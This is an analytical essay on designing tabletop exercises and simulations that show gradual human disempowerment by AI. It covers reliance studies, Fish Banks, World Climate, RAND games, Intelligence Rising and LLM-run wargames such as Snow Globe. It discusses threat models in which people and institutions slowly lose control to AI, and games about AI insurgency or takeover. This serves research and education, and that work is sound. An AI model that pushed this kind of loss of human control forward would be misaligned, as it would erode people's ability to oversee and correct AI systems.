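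Before seeing the results, participants ranked the ways they used AI. As a group they ranked asking for decisions fourth, but it was the most common use. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent use. The report surprised most of them. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they intended to hand fewer judgements to AI, and 23 thought they were using it more than they wanted to.

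Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may not notice their use of AI changing, like the frog in the story that doesn't notice the water heating up. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Participants reported how they used AI but not whether their use had changed, so someone who had misjudged their habits from the first day would have given the same answers as someone whose habits had slowly shifted. The study's classification of requests is also rather strict. Asking AI to write a text cancelling dinner counts as handing over a judgement because the AI decides what to say, though the user may have felt that they had made the only decision that mattered.

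Experiments can measure the change more closely. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks as easy as adding 27 and 56. One group only said how they would prefer to do each task, and chose AI for 33% of them. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. In another experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Using AI didn't save them any time. But the experiment took a single session, and Yu and colleagues accept that the effect could be simple inertia.

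In *The Dependency Dilemma*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2026) gave participants a machine-learning aid for solving logic puzzles, then withdrew it without warning halfway through. They compared these people with others who had solved the same puzzles entirely alone, and concluded that such aids can undermine the growth of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost access to an AI assistant did worse afterwards, and gave up more often, than people who had never used it.

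Such losses are not inevitable. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which people who mostly asked the AI for answers got worse at working alone, while those who asked for hints got better.

Some people clearly do notice. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students could partly tell when they were accepting AI suggestions too readily. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), the share of participants who checked the AI against a short video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% when it began to give misleading answers. Over the three rounds, though, more and more participants used the AI without watching the video.

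People may also notice their reliance and be happy with it. *DoubleAgents* (2025) reports that users of an AI assistant that took over coordination work from organisers rated their reliance on it at 4.90 out of 7 early on and 5.75 later. They said they had learned what the system would do and felt comfortable letting it act. Growing reliance can be a sensible response to a tool that works. Christiano also expected delegation to proceed this way, with each step looking like a good idea to the person taking it.

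With ratings like these, someone who answers 5 in the first week and 6 in the fourth has reported an increase, but the researcher makes that comparison, and the person may not be aware of having changed. A lack of reported change is just as hard to interpret. In a five-week experiment in 2024, described in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes grew more attached to it but did not report becoming more dependent. They may not have become more dependent, or they may have done so without noticing.

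There is little evidence for claims about years of delegation. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last one session. The 52 chat histories cover nearly four years, but they come from volunteers who already used AI regularly for personal questions, so they can't show how a department full of colleagues, auditors and rivals would behave.

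### Finding out which kind of neglect a game shows

A facilitator can fairly easily tell whether a trend is absent from an exercise or present but overlooked. Two groups play the same scenario, in which the number of officials who can work without AI falls at the same rate and has the same effects for both groups. One group sees the number on a track, while the other can find it out only by asking, as the mayors of Lohhausen had to. After each turn, every player privately writes down what has changed since the game began.

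If the group without the track never mentions the decline but the group with the track responds to it, the players without the track overlooked something they could have dealt with. If players in both groups write the decline down but do nothing, they noticed it and more likely had too few actions to spare. The written notes are important because a facilitator who only watches what players do cannot tell these cases apart.

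Neither group necessarily behaves as a real government would. A minister has months to think, a statistics office and an opposition looking for failures, so a minister should be less likely to miss a trend than a student with ten minutes and a graph. But those institutions mostly watch things that somebody already counts. Governments publish the national debt, so a minister who confuses it with the deficit can look it up. They don't usually publish how many public services could still run without AI, so for that trend the group without a track may be more realistic. The difference between the groups would then suggest how much a government could gain by starting to count those services.

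The experiments that take AI away suggest another way to use a tabletop exercise. Players usually represent officials who have relied on AI for years, but they haven't relied on it themselves. A facilitator could give them a real AI assistant to read the briefings and draft their actions, then switch it off before the final turn. If the results with arithmetic and reading also hold in this setting, some players would find that turn harder than if they had never had the assistant, and the facilitator could ask whether they had expected this. The players would rely on AI for only an afternoon, much less time than the officials they represent, but they would experience that reliance themselves instead of only reading about it in their roles.

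## How other fields have built games about slow problems

In laboratory simulations like Lohhausen, a computer simulates the slow trend and one person is usually in charge. Designers in several other fields have built games in which groups face slow trends, and the members argue, bargain and get in one another's way. RAND, which advises that classic war games best suit decisions in a crisis or conflict, has also built a game about a contest that stays below open conflict for years. For decades, teachers have run games about overfishing and climate change.

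### Influence in the Balkans, one card at a time

Governments sometimes try to weaken a rival without starting a war, for example by funding political parties, buying up newspapers or spreading false stories. Military writers call these gray zone tactics. Many take years to have any effect, which makes them hard to put into a game. *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of a game for RAND in which Russia, the United States and Europe compete for influence in the Balkans.

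Their first attempts were matrix games, in which players argue for and against an action's success, an umpire turns the arguments into odds, and someone rolls a die. Players floundered because they could do almost anything anywhere in Europe. Umpires ruled inconsistently, and everyone struggled to keep track of what had happened in each country. The final version therefore uses cards, a map and written odds.

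At the start, the Russian player picks three of ten Balkan countries to work on. Each country has four scores from −2 to +2, for its orientation towards Russia or the West, the quality of its government, the freedom of its media and its economic dependence on Russia. Two more tracks show NATO's unity and the stability of the Russian regime. The teams place cards face down on a timeline that has two rows for each country, one in three-month turns and the other in year-long turns. They turn over and explain their open actions but leave covert ones hidden. The adjudicators roll for each card and update the scores, which carry over to the next turn.

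The two rows let players run a slow campaign while responding to news. A team can spend a year training a country's judges and still react to a riot in March. The team can change its long-term plans only at set times, which represents bureaucratic inertia and the difficulty of coordinating with allies. Averch and Lavin had found that decisions in a game meet hardly any of the resistance that slows a real government. The rules here add some of that resistance without anyone having to act it out.

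A propaganda campaign may also achieve only a partial success in one turn, but enough of these will shift a country's orientation. As an invented example, suppose a campaign has a 40% chance of a partial success every three months, and every two partial successes move the orientation score by one point. Over three years a team could expect about five, enough to move a country two points, or half the length of the scale, though no single turn would look decisive. The scores also affect one another. If the media become less free, propaganda works better, the country drifts towards Russia, and Western help for its institutions is less likely to succeed.

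Play rarely covers more than three years. Wasser and colleagues accept that this limits what the game can show about long competitions, and they suggest longer turns. A bigger difference from slow loss of control is that somebody intends most of the change in the game. The country drifts towards Russia because the Russian player keeps playing cards, so the other teams know there is an opponent to look for. The main exception is unrest, which can break out by itself in a divided and badly governed country.

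RAND's *Competing in the Gray Zone* bases its findings on how people behaved in the games, along with other research. That is a reasonable way to study strategies, but Wasser and colleagues did not measure whether players understood slow competition better afterwards, so it is unclear whether the year-long row made anyone think further ahead.

### Populations without a player

The missing public is a more serious problem for games about insurgency, because both sides are fighting for the public's loyalty. The commercial board game series COIN (short for counterinsurgency) began in 2012 with Volko Ruhnke's *Andean Abyss*, about the war in Colombia. Each region has a population and a marker showing its people's attitude to the government on a five-step scale, from active opposition to active support. When one of the few propaganda cards in the event deck turns up, the ordinary fighting pauses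 while the factions collect money, spend some of it on winning people over and check whether anyone has won the game.

The time between propaganda cards varies, so players know only roughly when the next one is due. A faction that neglects public support to win battles may face the count sooner than it hoped. The uncertainty also makes it harder for players to throw everything into a last move, a problem Rubel saw in games with a known end. But the population makes no decisions of its own. The game represents a million people as a number on a region, and their support shifts when a faction spends resources to win them over or frightens them.

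A computer can keep track of more groups than a board can. *The Peace Support Operations Model* (Gaffney and Hanley, 2010) describes a war game about stabilising a country. People make the decisions, and a model centred on the population calculates the consequences, drawing on social science, economics and psychology. The model can represent a more varied public than a marker with five positions can, but players can no longer read the rule on a card and dispute it.

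### Four years on a lake

Fish Banks is a game about a problem that nobody intends to cause. Dennis Meadows of the University of New Hampshire developed it to teach managers and officials about using natural resources. Teams run fishing companies that start with the same money and ships, and each company tries to make as much profit as possible. Each turn represents a year, in which teams buy or sell ships and decide whether and where to fish. The fish breed and die without anyone declaring an action.

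*Solutions to Assignment #17* (1999), from a course at MIT, shows how a turn works by giving the equations for a model based on the game. A small lake holds 120,000 fish. Each year 1.5 young hatch for every fish, or 180,000 in total. The fish live eight months on average, so 180,000 also die each year, and the population would stay the same if nobody fished. But four families each have a boat that catches 20 fish a day. Over 365 days they take 29,200 fish, which leaves 90,800.

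In the second year 136,200 fish hatch. The lake is less crowded, so the fish live slightly longer and only about 127,500 die. The lake gains 8,700 fish, but the families catch another 27,900. The table continues the calculation for four years, with one step per year. A computer that recalculates many times a year would give somewhat different figures along the way.

| Year | Fish at the start | Natural growth | Fish caught | Daily catch per boat |
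|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 0 | 29,200 | 20 |
| 2 | 90,800 | 8,700 | 27,900 | 19 |
| 3 | 71,600 | 10,100 | 23,100 | 16 |
| 4 | 58,600 | 9,900 | 13,600 | 9 |

The lake loses a quarter of its fish in the first year, and the next year each boat brings home one fewer fish a day. A family could easily blame that on bad luck. The daily catch drops sharply only in the fourth year, and by then half the fish are gone. In MIT's model, the stock eventually settles at about 53,000. If the families buy nets that double the catch, it settles at 43,000, and if they also double the number of boats, it settles at 32,000.

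The same equations show why each family would buy a second boat, even though they all end up much worse off if everyone does. A boat costs $20,000 to buy and $10,000 a year to run, and a fish sells for $5. If every family keeps to one boat, each makes about $70,000 over the first three years. If one family buys a second boat at the start, it makes about $96,000 and the others make about $58,000 each. If all four buy one, each makes about $41,000, and in the third year they all lose money.

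What players can see affects how soon they notice a slow problem. *Building the Fish Banks Model and Renewable Resource Depletion* (Whelan, 1994) explains a one-player version in which the screen graphs profits, ships and catches, but not the number of fish. The player has to infer the stock from the catch, and the catch doesn't fall much until the stock is dangerously low. This is harder than Cronin and colleagues' department store puzzle, because the player doesn't even see how many fish hatch and die.

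Whelan reports that thousands of people around the world have played Fish Banks, and that the companies always build too many ships, catch fish faster than the fish can breed, and earn far less than they could have. He gives no counts, and players told to maximise profit may behave worse than people whose children will want to fish there. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented real fishing communities that agreed on limits and kept to them for a long time. But the approaching end of the game doesn't fully explain the overfishing, since on the MIT lake overbuilding makes everyone poorer within three years.

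In *Fishbanks*, an online version by Meadows, Sterman and King, instructors can also test remedies by introducing permits, quotas or auctions of new boats. According to Forio's *Fishbanks*, play takes 45 to 75 minutes and the discussion afterwards takes 30 to 90, so a class may spend longer working out what happened than playing. Checkpoint eLearning reports that a class can also spread the game over a whole semester. Players might then wait a week or two to see the results of a decision, a little like the delay that a one-day exercise removes. Whether this makes them more patient is an open question.

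### A century per round

Some games about climate and defence cover years much faster by jumping ahead. In 2008 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, held a climate game in which American, Chinese, Indian and European teams negotiated in an imagined 2015. RAND's *Hedgemony*, a board game about defence strategy, offers "five years of defense planning in four hours", according to *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game That's Like 'Risk'*. Jumping ahead is easy, but someone has to decide what happened in the years the players skipped.

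In World Climate, a computer model does this. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) describes the exercise in detail. Players join one of six delegations, representing the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. They try to agree on a way to keep warming well below 2 °C by 2100. Each delegation chooses the years in which its emissions will stop growing and start to fall, and how fast they will fall. It also decides how much to do about forests, and how much money to give to a climate fund or request from it.

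The facilitator enters the pledges into a model called C-ROADS, which tracks carbon through the air, plants, soil and four layers of ocean. It takes about a second to calculate temperature and sea level up to 2100. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, often leading to about 3.3 °C of warming. Under these pledges, emissions tend to peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Many players expect the carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, and are puzzled when it keeps rising.

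The facilitator then compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions flow in about twice as fast as oceans and plants remove them, so the level keeps rising until emissions fall by about half, assuming removal stays the same. After this explanation, the delegations negotiate again. Some organisers also make the consequences harder to ignore, as in a session at MIT where a blue tarpaulin represented the rising sea (McCauley, 2011).

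In World Climate, unlike in most tabletop exercises, the clock does not move on between rounds. Players make pledges for the whole century, see where these lead, and go back to the beginning to make better ones. The game therefore avoids having to either cover a short period or skip most of the chances to intervene, as games with few turns otherwise must. But real governments cannot replay the century, so although World Climate can teach people what a slow trend requires of them, it is much less useful for finding out whether they would have noticed the trend in time.

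The pledges are also unusually reliable. A delegation that promises to cut emissions by 3% a year from 2035 does so for 65 years, regardless of elections or recessions. Adding players makes the delegations larger but doesn't change how their pledges are carried out. Climate Interactive, the organisation behind the exercise, recommends groups of eight to 50 and says it can work with 500. The largest session that Rooney-Varga and colleagues studied had 270 people, but they still made six sets of pledges. A large group can show how hard it is for the members of a delegation to agree, but it models a population only if its members can act separately, as the four families did when they bought boats.

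### What players learned

World Climate has better evidence behind it than the other games. Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The 2,042 participants ranged from schoolchildren to business executives, and the analysis included the roughly 42% who answered enough questions in both surveys. The share who answered correctly on how carbon dioxide accumulates rose from 33% before the exercise to 50% afterwards. Among Americans who opposed regulation of markets, a group that often doubts climate science, it rose from 31% to 53%.

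This is an improvement on a question that people usually get wrong, though half the participants still got it wrong within days of the session. Participants also became somewhat more hopeful. On scales from zero to one, their sense of urgency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and their intention to act from 0.81 to 0.85. Those who started with low scores gained the most, while those who started with high scores slipped a little. The researchers point out that high scorers had little room to rise, but scores at either extreme also tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time.

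The researchers cite evidence that lectures on climate change have little effect, but they did not test this with a comparison group. The first survey may also have alerted participants to what they were supposed to learn. Some of the researchers had helped build C-ROADS and ran sessions themselves. It is also easy for participants to say they intend to act when they have just finished an absorbing session.

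Later studies have looked for action as well as intentions. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) covers 949 people who used a related model, some in a role-play with teams for energy companies, finance and farming as well as governments. The roughly 290 who completed matching surveys became better at telling policies with a large effect, such as a carbon price, from popular ones with a small effect, such as planting forests. Most of the 42 people interviewed said they had since acted or planned to, including by changing investment strategies. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) summarises research with more than 1,200 people, many of whom credited the exercise with things they had done in the following months. These are participants' own accounts, and some people may credit an event they enjoyed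 for things they already meant to do.

In the 2018 results, people whose sense of urgency or hope grew also became more willing to act, but gains in knowledge made no clear difference. If motivation comes mostly from feelings, an exercise with a bad model might motivate people just as well as one with a good model. This is a risk for anyone who copies the exercise, though it is tolerable with climate change because the model is good.

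### Borrowing the devices for AI

C-ROADS closely reproduces measurements going back to 1850 and agrees with much larger climate models. Biologists can survey a fish population, and they broadly agree that crowding slows its growth. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much people influence their own culture or control their institutions, or an accepted equation for how either changes. A designer who adds a track for human control to a game about AI therefore has to make up both the number and the rule that changes it.

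Made-up numbers are not always a serious problem. Whelan acknowledges that the figures in his fishing game are unrealistic, but says this doesn't affect the general pattern. He can say so because people agree on how the parts of a fishery affect each other. They disagree about how slow loss of control works. Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to make the next one easier, while Jedlička expects people to organise against their own decline, which would make the next loss harder.

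Suppose a track for human control starts at 100 and would fall by five points a turn if nothing else happened. Under a rule that follows Kulveit and colleagues, it also falls by a tenth of the points already lost. A rule that follows Jedlička instead subtracts that tenth from the five-point fall. After four turns the track stands at 77 under the first rule and 83 under the second, a difference players would barely notice. After eight turns it stands at 43 and 72. Under the first rule it reaches zero in the twelfth turn, and under the second it never falls below 50. The players may have done nothing different, in which case the game ended in ruin or a tolerable compromise only because of whether the designer added or subtracted that tenth.

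The Balkan game falls between the lake and this track in how much evidence its designers had. Wasser and colleagues could base many of their starting scores on published indexes, such as the World Bank's ratings of governments and Freedom House's ratings of the press, and then ask experts to check them. They took the odds of success from research on similar tactics and from experts in earlier games, and they do not claim that these odds are correct. Many designers think that social and political outcomes are too complex for such rules and leave them to an umpire. Wasser and colleagues answer that the gray zone may be a new label but most of the tactics are old, so people have studied how well they work. A designer of an AI game can say the same about propaganda or lobbying, but less easily about a ministry that has handed over most of its decisions to machines, because there are no past cases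 to study.

Leaving a process out of a game is also an assumption. If a game has no track for human control and nobody mentions the subject, control stays at its starting level, so the designer has in effect set its rate of change at zero. Few people who study AI would defend that rate, but players rarely object to a rule that nobody wrote down. Putting the rule on a card, even as a minus sign, lets them challenge it. In the Balkan game, the cards listed what affected each action's chances, and when players convinced the adjudicators that a rule was wrong, the adjudicators changed it during play. Users of C-ROADS can likewise change how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and see what difference it makes.

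That argument is sound, but a written rule can mislead people in a way that a missing one can't. Wasser and colleagues worried that players would take the game's odds for forecasts, and that errors would compound where one score fed into another, so they explained the game's limits at the start and end. World Climate shows that two or three hours with a model can change how people feel and what they intend to do. A track that sinks to zero might alarm ministers just as much if the plus sign were wrong. An explicit rule is therefore an improvement mainly when players can change it and the organisers run the game with both signs and report both results.

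Some of the devices need much less theory. Rules that let players change their long-term plans only once a year would work as well for a ministry's AI contracts as for propaganda in Serbia. Economic delegation is also quite similar to the lake, since each firm gains by replacing staff and all draw on the same supply of people who can do the work without AI. A designer can count those people, and could let the firms' output hold up while the number of people falls, as the daily catch did. Cultural drift has no obvious equivalent of the boats or the fish, so instead of scoring culture out of ten, a designer might do better to write two rival histories of the next twenty years and let players argue about them.

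## How AI games have tried to show slow loss of control

Intelligence Rising uses "concerns" to represent harms that build up, and these help lower the game's stability score when nobody deals with them. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the designers added concerns when they made an online version in 2020 and 2021. They wrote the concerns in advance and tied them to the technology tree, so new AI products bring new concerns.

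### Harms that arrive with a product

Concerns avoid one difficulty of showing slow change in a tabletop exercise. Players may protest if a facilitator suddenly announces that a ministry has lost its skills, but they have less reason to dispute a harm that the designers wrote down before the game and that follows from something a player built.

During play, government teams mostly used their actions to address concerns raised by companies' recent products, and seldom to address future ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the players often struggled to think of effective regulations, and take this as a reason for real governments to bring in outside experts early. That may be right, though half an hour and two actions might be too little for anyone to show much inventiveness.

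The bigger gap is that only harms count as concerns, so an AI system that drafts contracts badly could produce a concern, but one that drafts them well would not. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about systems that work well, because those lead firms and ministries to do without people.

A designer could write a concern that follows from success. Suppose a ministry adopts a good AI system, and a turn later the concern "nobody here can do this without AI" appears. Removing it takes one action that turn, two the next and four the turn after. A government team with two actions a turn could easily remove it at first. A turn later, removing it would take both actions, and after that the team could no longer do it in a single turn. The doubling is invented, but it would let players encounter the problem while it was still easy to fix.

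In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research into governing the most advanced AI models. If it works like the technology tree, a team has to adopt some policies before it can adopt others. That would help with a weakness in the earlier games, whose players rarely seemed aware that early choices would limit later ones. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where the game began, lists how people think about this path dependence as one of the things the game is meant to study. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded every game with the policy tree from their analysis, so their findings can't show whether it made a difference.

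A tree of policies also steers players towards ideas researchers have already had. This one draws on work about advanced models, so it probably helps players more with a dangerous new model than with a ministry whose staff have forgotten how to process applications.

The designers add rules when players want them. For example, competition for computing power became so important that they created a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request. They could do the same for dependence on AI, but players are more likely to ask for better rules about what they competed over during the game.

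### Economic disruption as an emergency

The subject of RAND's 26 games about economic disruption is much closer to slow loss of control than a robot attack is. In the report on them, Sytsma describes a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Robot Insurgency was mostly about technical control. A game that also covers whether people still accept their institutions at least includes the part of the story that Kulveit and colleagues care about.

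Still, the report presents the collapse as an event to prepare for, which follows from the design of the series. Smith and colleagues explain that every scenario has to be both an acute crisis for national or economic security and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. An economy that loses three million jobs in a quarter meets the first condition. If it loses the same number over ten years, at 25,000 a month, there is no obvious day on which to call the president's advisers together. The games therefore suit Kasirzadeh's account, in which years of damage end in a collapse, better than one in which the collapse never comes.

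RAND has also changed the roles people play in its exercises. In those described in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a summary on a public discussion site, players acted as business and civil society leaders. This change makes sense for studying economic delegation, because a player who runs a company can decide whether to replace its managers with AI systems, while a national security official would normally hear about it afterwards, if at all.

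Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, used five RAND tabletop exercises, along with interviews and earlier research, to work out what such leaders could do. They observe that most of AI's effects appear in places the state does not directly control. They suggest that even small firms that use AI could name an executive responsible for it, list everything they use it for, and write procedures for people to override it where the consequences are serious. Large purchasers and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers and unions could plan for workers who have to change jobs.

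These proposals would do more to address a slow loss of control than the shutdown switches that players wanted in Robot Insurgency. The inventory is especially useful because hardly anyone counts how many services could still run without AI. If hospitals and benefit offices kept such inventories and noted which tasks their staff could still do by hand, a government could add up the results every year and have a real version of the track that game designers have to invent.

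The report doesn't show that business leaders ask for better things than presidential advisers do. The inventory could have come from an interview or a book rather than from any of the five exercises.

### A labour market with no bad headlines

The most carefully described slow process comes from a workshop about jobs. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* sets out the plan for the two-day workshop in Washington in July 2026. Partnership on AI ran it with the Windfall Trust for people from unions, industry and civil society. Participants were to imagine themselves in two versions of 2030.

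In the "Fast" version, AI and robotics advance quickly, and jobs disappear faster than new ones replace them. The owners of the machines collect most of the gains before tax and welfare systems can adjust. In the "Slow" version, AI keeps improving but at a falling rate, and it mostly affects office work. More people have too few hours, short contracts or incomes that vary from month to month. Little of this shows up in the unemployment rate, so governments don't respond.

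The Slow scenario is valuable because it explains why nobody acts. It identifies the statistic people will be watching and why it will mislead them, whereas many accounts of slow change say only that people will fail to notice it. A facilitator could show that statistic on a track that stays nearly flat, and keep the number of people with unstable incomes in a folder that players have to ask for.

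The workshop used backcasting instead. Participants began in 2030 and worked backwards to what they would have needed to start in 2026, so nobody had to play the years between. But because the organisers had already told them what was wrong, the exercise could not test whether a union or a labour ministry would have spotted it.

Participants also looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking in either future. This is reasonable when nobody knows how fast AI will develop, but it works against measures that help only with slow change. For example, a better count of people with too few hours of work might matter a great deal in the Slow scenario but look like a waste of money in the Fast one, where everybody can see the job losses anyway.

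People disagree about how far AI is responsible even for current layoffs. Partnership on AI reports that American employers linked more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Some observers think these companies used AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Game designers have even less evidence about jobs that companies never advertise than about these publicly announced layoffs.

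Of the exercises here, this workshop comes closest to being built around a slow process. But it is about income, not control, and the organisers announced it as scenario planning rather than a game with moves and countermoves. They planned to publish a report in autumn 2026 and recommendations by the end of that year.

### Spectators as the public

AI games have tended to show public opinion as a sudden outburst. In two examples, the public matters once it is angry enough to threaten somebody. In The Endgame, the public attempted a coup. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, describes leading AI companies holding war games that appear to prepare for a political revolt against their products.

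A game designer who took part in The Endgame has proposed having a large group of spectators play the public. They could vote in elections, own small firms or a little capital, start AI companies, or form terrorist groups. Governments and companies would have to keep them reasonably happy or risk losing their positions. The designer considers the public the hardest part of the game to model, and leans towards having individual players each command a section of the population as leaders of labour, human rights or anti-AI movements.

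Votes by spectators would show public support better than complaints from three players. With three people, support for a government can only be zero, a third, two thirds or everybody. Sixty spectators voting after every turn could show it slipping from 55% to 50% to 47%. Nobody would have to make up a formula for public opinion, because the votes would supply the number.

But the spectators would only have watched AI spread for an afternoon. None of them would have lost a career to it or spent three years confiding in a chatbot. They might change their votes because a player made a good speech. That happens in politics, but it isn't how most people come to trust a machine.

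Movement leaders bring back the problem of one player deciding for a whole group, since a union leader could call every worker in the country out on strike. The same designer avoids this problem for capital by proposing separate investors who buy stakes in different companies and want different things, instead of a single "Capital" team as in The Endgame. The game could treat unions the same way, with rival leaders competing for the same members.

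The proposal also includes a player who runs a news network and writes bulletins from interviews with the others, an idea from the game *Watch the Skies*. Organisers could let the spectators learn about the world only through these bulletins. The reporter would have a deadline every turn and would surely report a naval blockade rather than a fall in staff training. Real newspapers would too, so here the bias would be part of what the game represents. Afterwards, a facilitator could compare the bulletins with the tracks and show everyone what the public never heard about.

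In this design, the people playing the AI start with almost nothing to do and gain abilities as companies release better models. AI therefore rises slowly within the game, which it did not do in The Endgame. The humans in the game, however, would be just as capable in the last turn as in the first. The designer hoped to test the game in mid-2026.

### What a writer can follow and a player can test

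Written scenarios, unlike games, aren't limited by the number of turns or players. *The future of AI*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. Its "Big AI" scenario follows economic delegation and cultural drift together for more than three years, which none of the race games did.

In late 2025, companies in this story adopt AI agents because the agents have finally become reliable enough, not because of a sudden technical advance. In 2026 the agents order groceries and arrange people's schedules, and some young people begin to prefer AI companions to real relationships. Switching providers gets harder as each agent becomes tied to more of its user's life. In one ending, people are handing over whole tasks, such as hiring staff and negotiating contracts, by late 2027. In the other, desk workers in 2028 depend on five American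 companies because they have no practical alternative.

Readers can see how each step in the scenarios makes the next one likely. CFG worked on the set from August 2024 to April 2025 and revised it after several rounds of comments, so it had eight months to think about changes that a facilitator has to improvise in minutes. The scenarios' dates are now outdated.

The ending with the five companies nevertheless turns into a showdown. Three American firms still operating in Europe press the EU to weaken its rules and hint that they might leave. The European Commission refuses, and within weeks American firms begin to suspend their services. The writers had no clock or facilitator, yet they still finished with a crisis, which suggests that turns and seats aren't the only cause of such endings. Story writers like climaxes too, and a crisis may be the clearest way to show who depends on whom.

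In CFG's other ending, Europe develops a competitive AI company, customers can change providers, and by late 2028 many rich countries report modest economic growth from AI. Many office workers are struggling, while others start businesses. Players who reached this ending would probably not feel that they had finished a game.

The scenarios cannot test whether the people in them would behave as written. In the mild ending, one American firm leaves Europe and the other four stay. In the harsh one, two suspend operations early on and the remaining three threaten to leave together. The outcome depends heavily on whether the firms act together, and each ending assumes a different answer. A firm that stayed while its rivals left would have the European market to itself, so the threat may be weaker than it looks.

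Schelling thought games were useful for questions like this, where each firm has to guess what the others will do. A designer could hand out "Big AI" as the history, open the game in 2028, and assign separate players to the three firms, the Commission and a few member states. The players would start out dependent on AI, as players in crisis games usually do, but they would have read how that dependence slowly developed before they began bargaining.

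### Economic models and their missing citizens

Economists can follow a slow trend through many more futures than a writer can. RAND (2025) reports that Tobias Sytsma compared automation policies across thousands of modelled futures, looking for policies that would allow growth while limiting inequality. A game designer who doesn't know whether each loss of influence speeds up or slows down the next could use the same method, modelling both possibilities at many different rates before choosing what to show players.

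Such models measure economic quantities such as GDP. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. The document compares this with earlier forecasts, several of which expect AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. A country's GDP could rise by 32% whether its citizens were firmly in charge or had hardly any say.

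Government revenue is more informative, since Kulveit and colleagues think a state stays responsive to its people partly because it needs their taxes. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) examine how the US government's income could change if AI does the work. They suggest that policymakers could consider regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few firms end up with enormous profits.

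A special tax might well repair the budget, but it would also give the government an income that depends on AI companies instead of workers, which is the condition that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The tax could be both a remedy and a step towards disempowerment, since the money might pay for generous benefits while the people who received them lost their influence. A treasury official and a union leader could usefully argue about that in a game, whereas an economic model includes the objection only if the modeller thought of it first.

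### Ten thousand decisions a minute

Language models could in principle let a game cover as long a period as an economic model does and still include people who say unexpected things. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system for this purpose. Earlier attempts to automate games had mostly dealt with fixed lists of moves, but a language model can also handle games in which players may try anything they can describe.

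In the basic procedure, a program gives the model a description of a citizen and an account of what has happened so far, and prompts it to generate this person's next action. It does the same for every other citizen, firm and official. Then it passes all the actions to another copy of the model, which determines their effects and writes the next part of the story. The program adds that to the account and starts the next turn.

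A designer could create 1,000 citizens and let each take one action every three months for ten years. That would produce 40,000 actions over 40 turns, while the four teams in Intelligence Rising take only 56 policy actions even in a game that covers fourteen years. The rate at which people hand over decisions would depend on what the citizens and firms did, so nobody would have to set it in advance at, say, 5% every quarter. The designer could then run the decade a hundred times to see how much the rate varied.

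Snow Globe has some of the parts needed to show slow loss of control. It comes from In-Q-Tel, a firm that has worked on it with the CIA. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that it can play characters, write injects, judge results and run whole games repeatedly without people. They report on a much more modest game from April 2025, in which six people, each with an AI assistant, worked out a response to an international crisis. Snow Globe can keep playing after human players would have to go home, but the first library of ready-made scenarios that In-Q-Tel connected to it is a collection of 496 historical crises.

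Matlin and Riedl (2026) raise three objections to leaving such games to language models. The models' rulings are opaque, the roles tend to merge, and the models fail at strategic imagination. These objections matter more for games about a decade of slow change than for games about a missile conflict that lasts a weekend.

Before the April game, Brennan and colleagues surveyed players and built an assistant to suit each one, and were surprised by how alike the assistants behaved. They attribute this partly to their survey and methods. They also noticed that one small model kept drifting towards diplomacy even when its role called for something else, and that a larger model did so less. Six characters they wrote more deliberately, including a pacifist and an aggressor, did behave differently. These models were small or early by today's standards, and newer ones may stay in character better.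 But most of a thousand ordinary citizens would differ in subtler ways than a pacifist and an aggressor do.

Even slight similarity between answers can make a large group's average much less reliable. If *n* answers all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 citizens are equivalent to a little over three independent ones, about the size of the public in The Endgame. Even with a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to only about 20.

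Real people influence one another too, so some similarity among simulated citizens is realistic. If a factory closes, for example, everyone in the town might plausibly become gloomy. Similarity is a problem when it comes from the model and would appear whatever happened in the story. The designer can check for this by replaying the same decade with a different company's model. If citizens hand their decisions to AI at twice the rate under one model as under the other, at least part of the result comes from the models.

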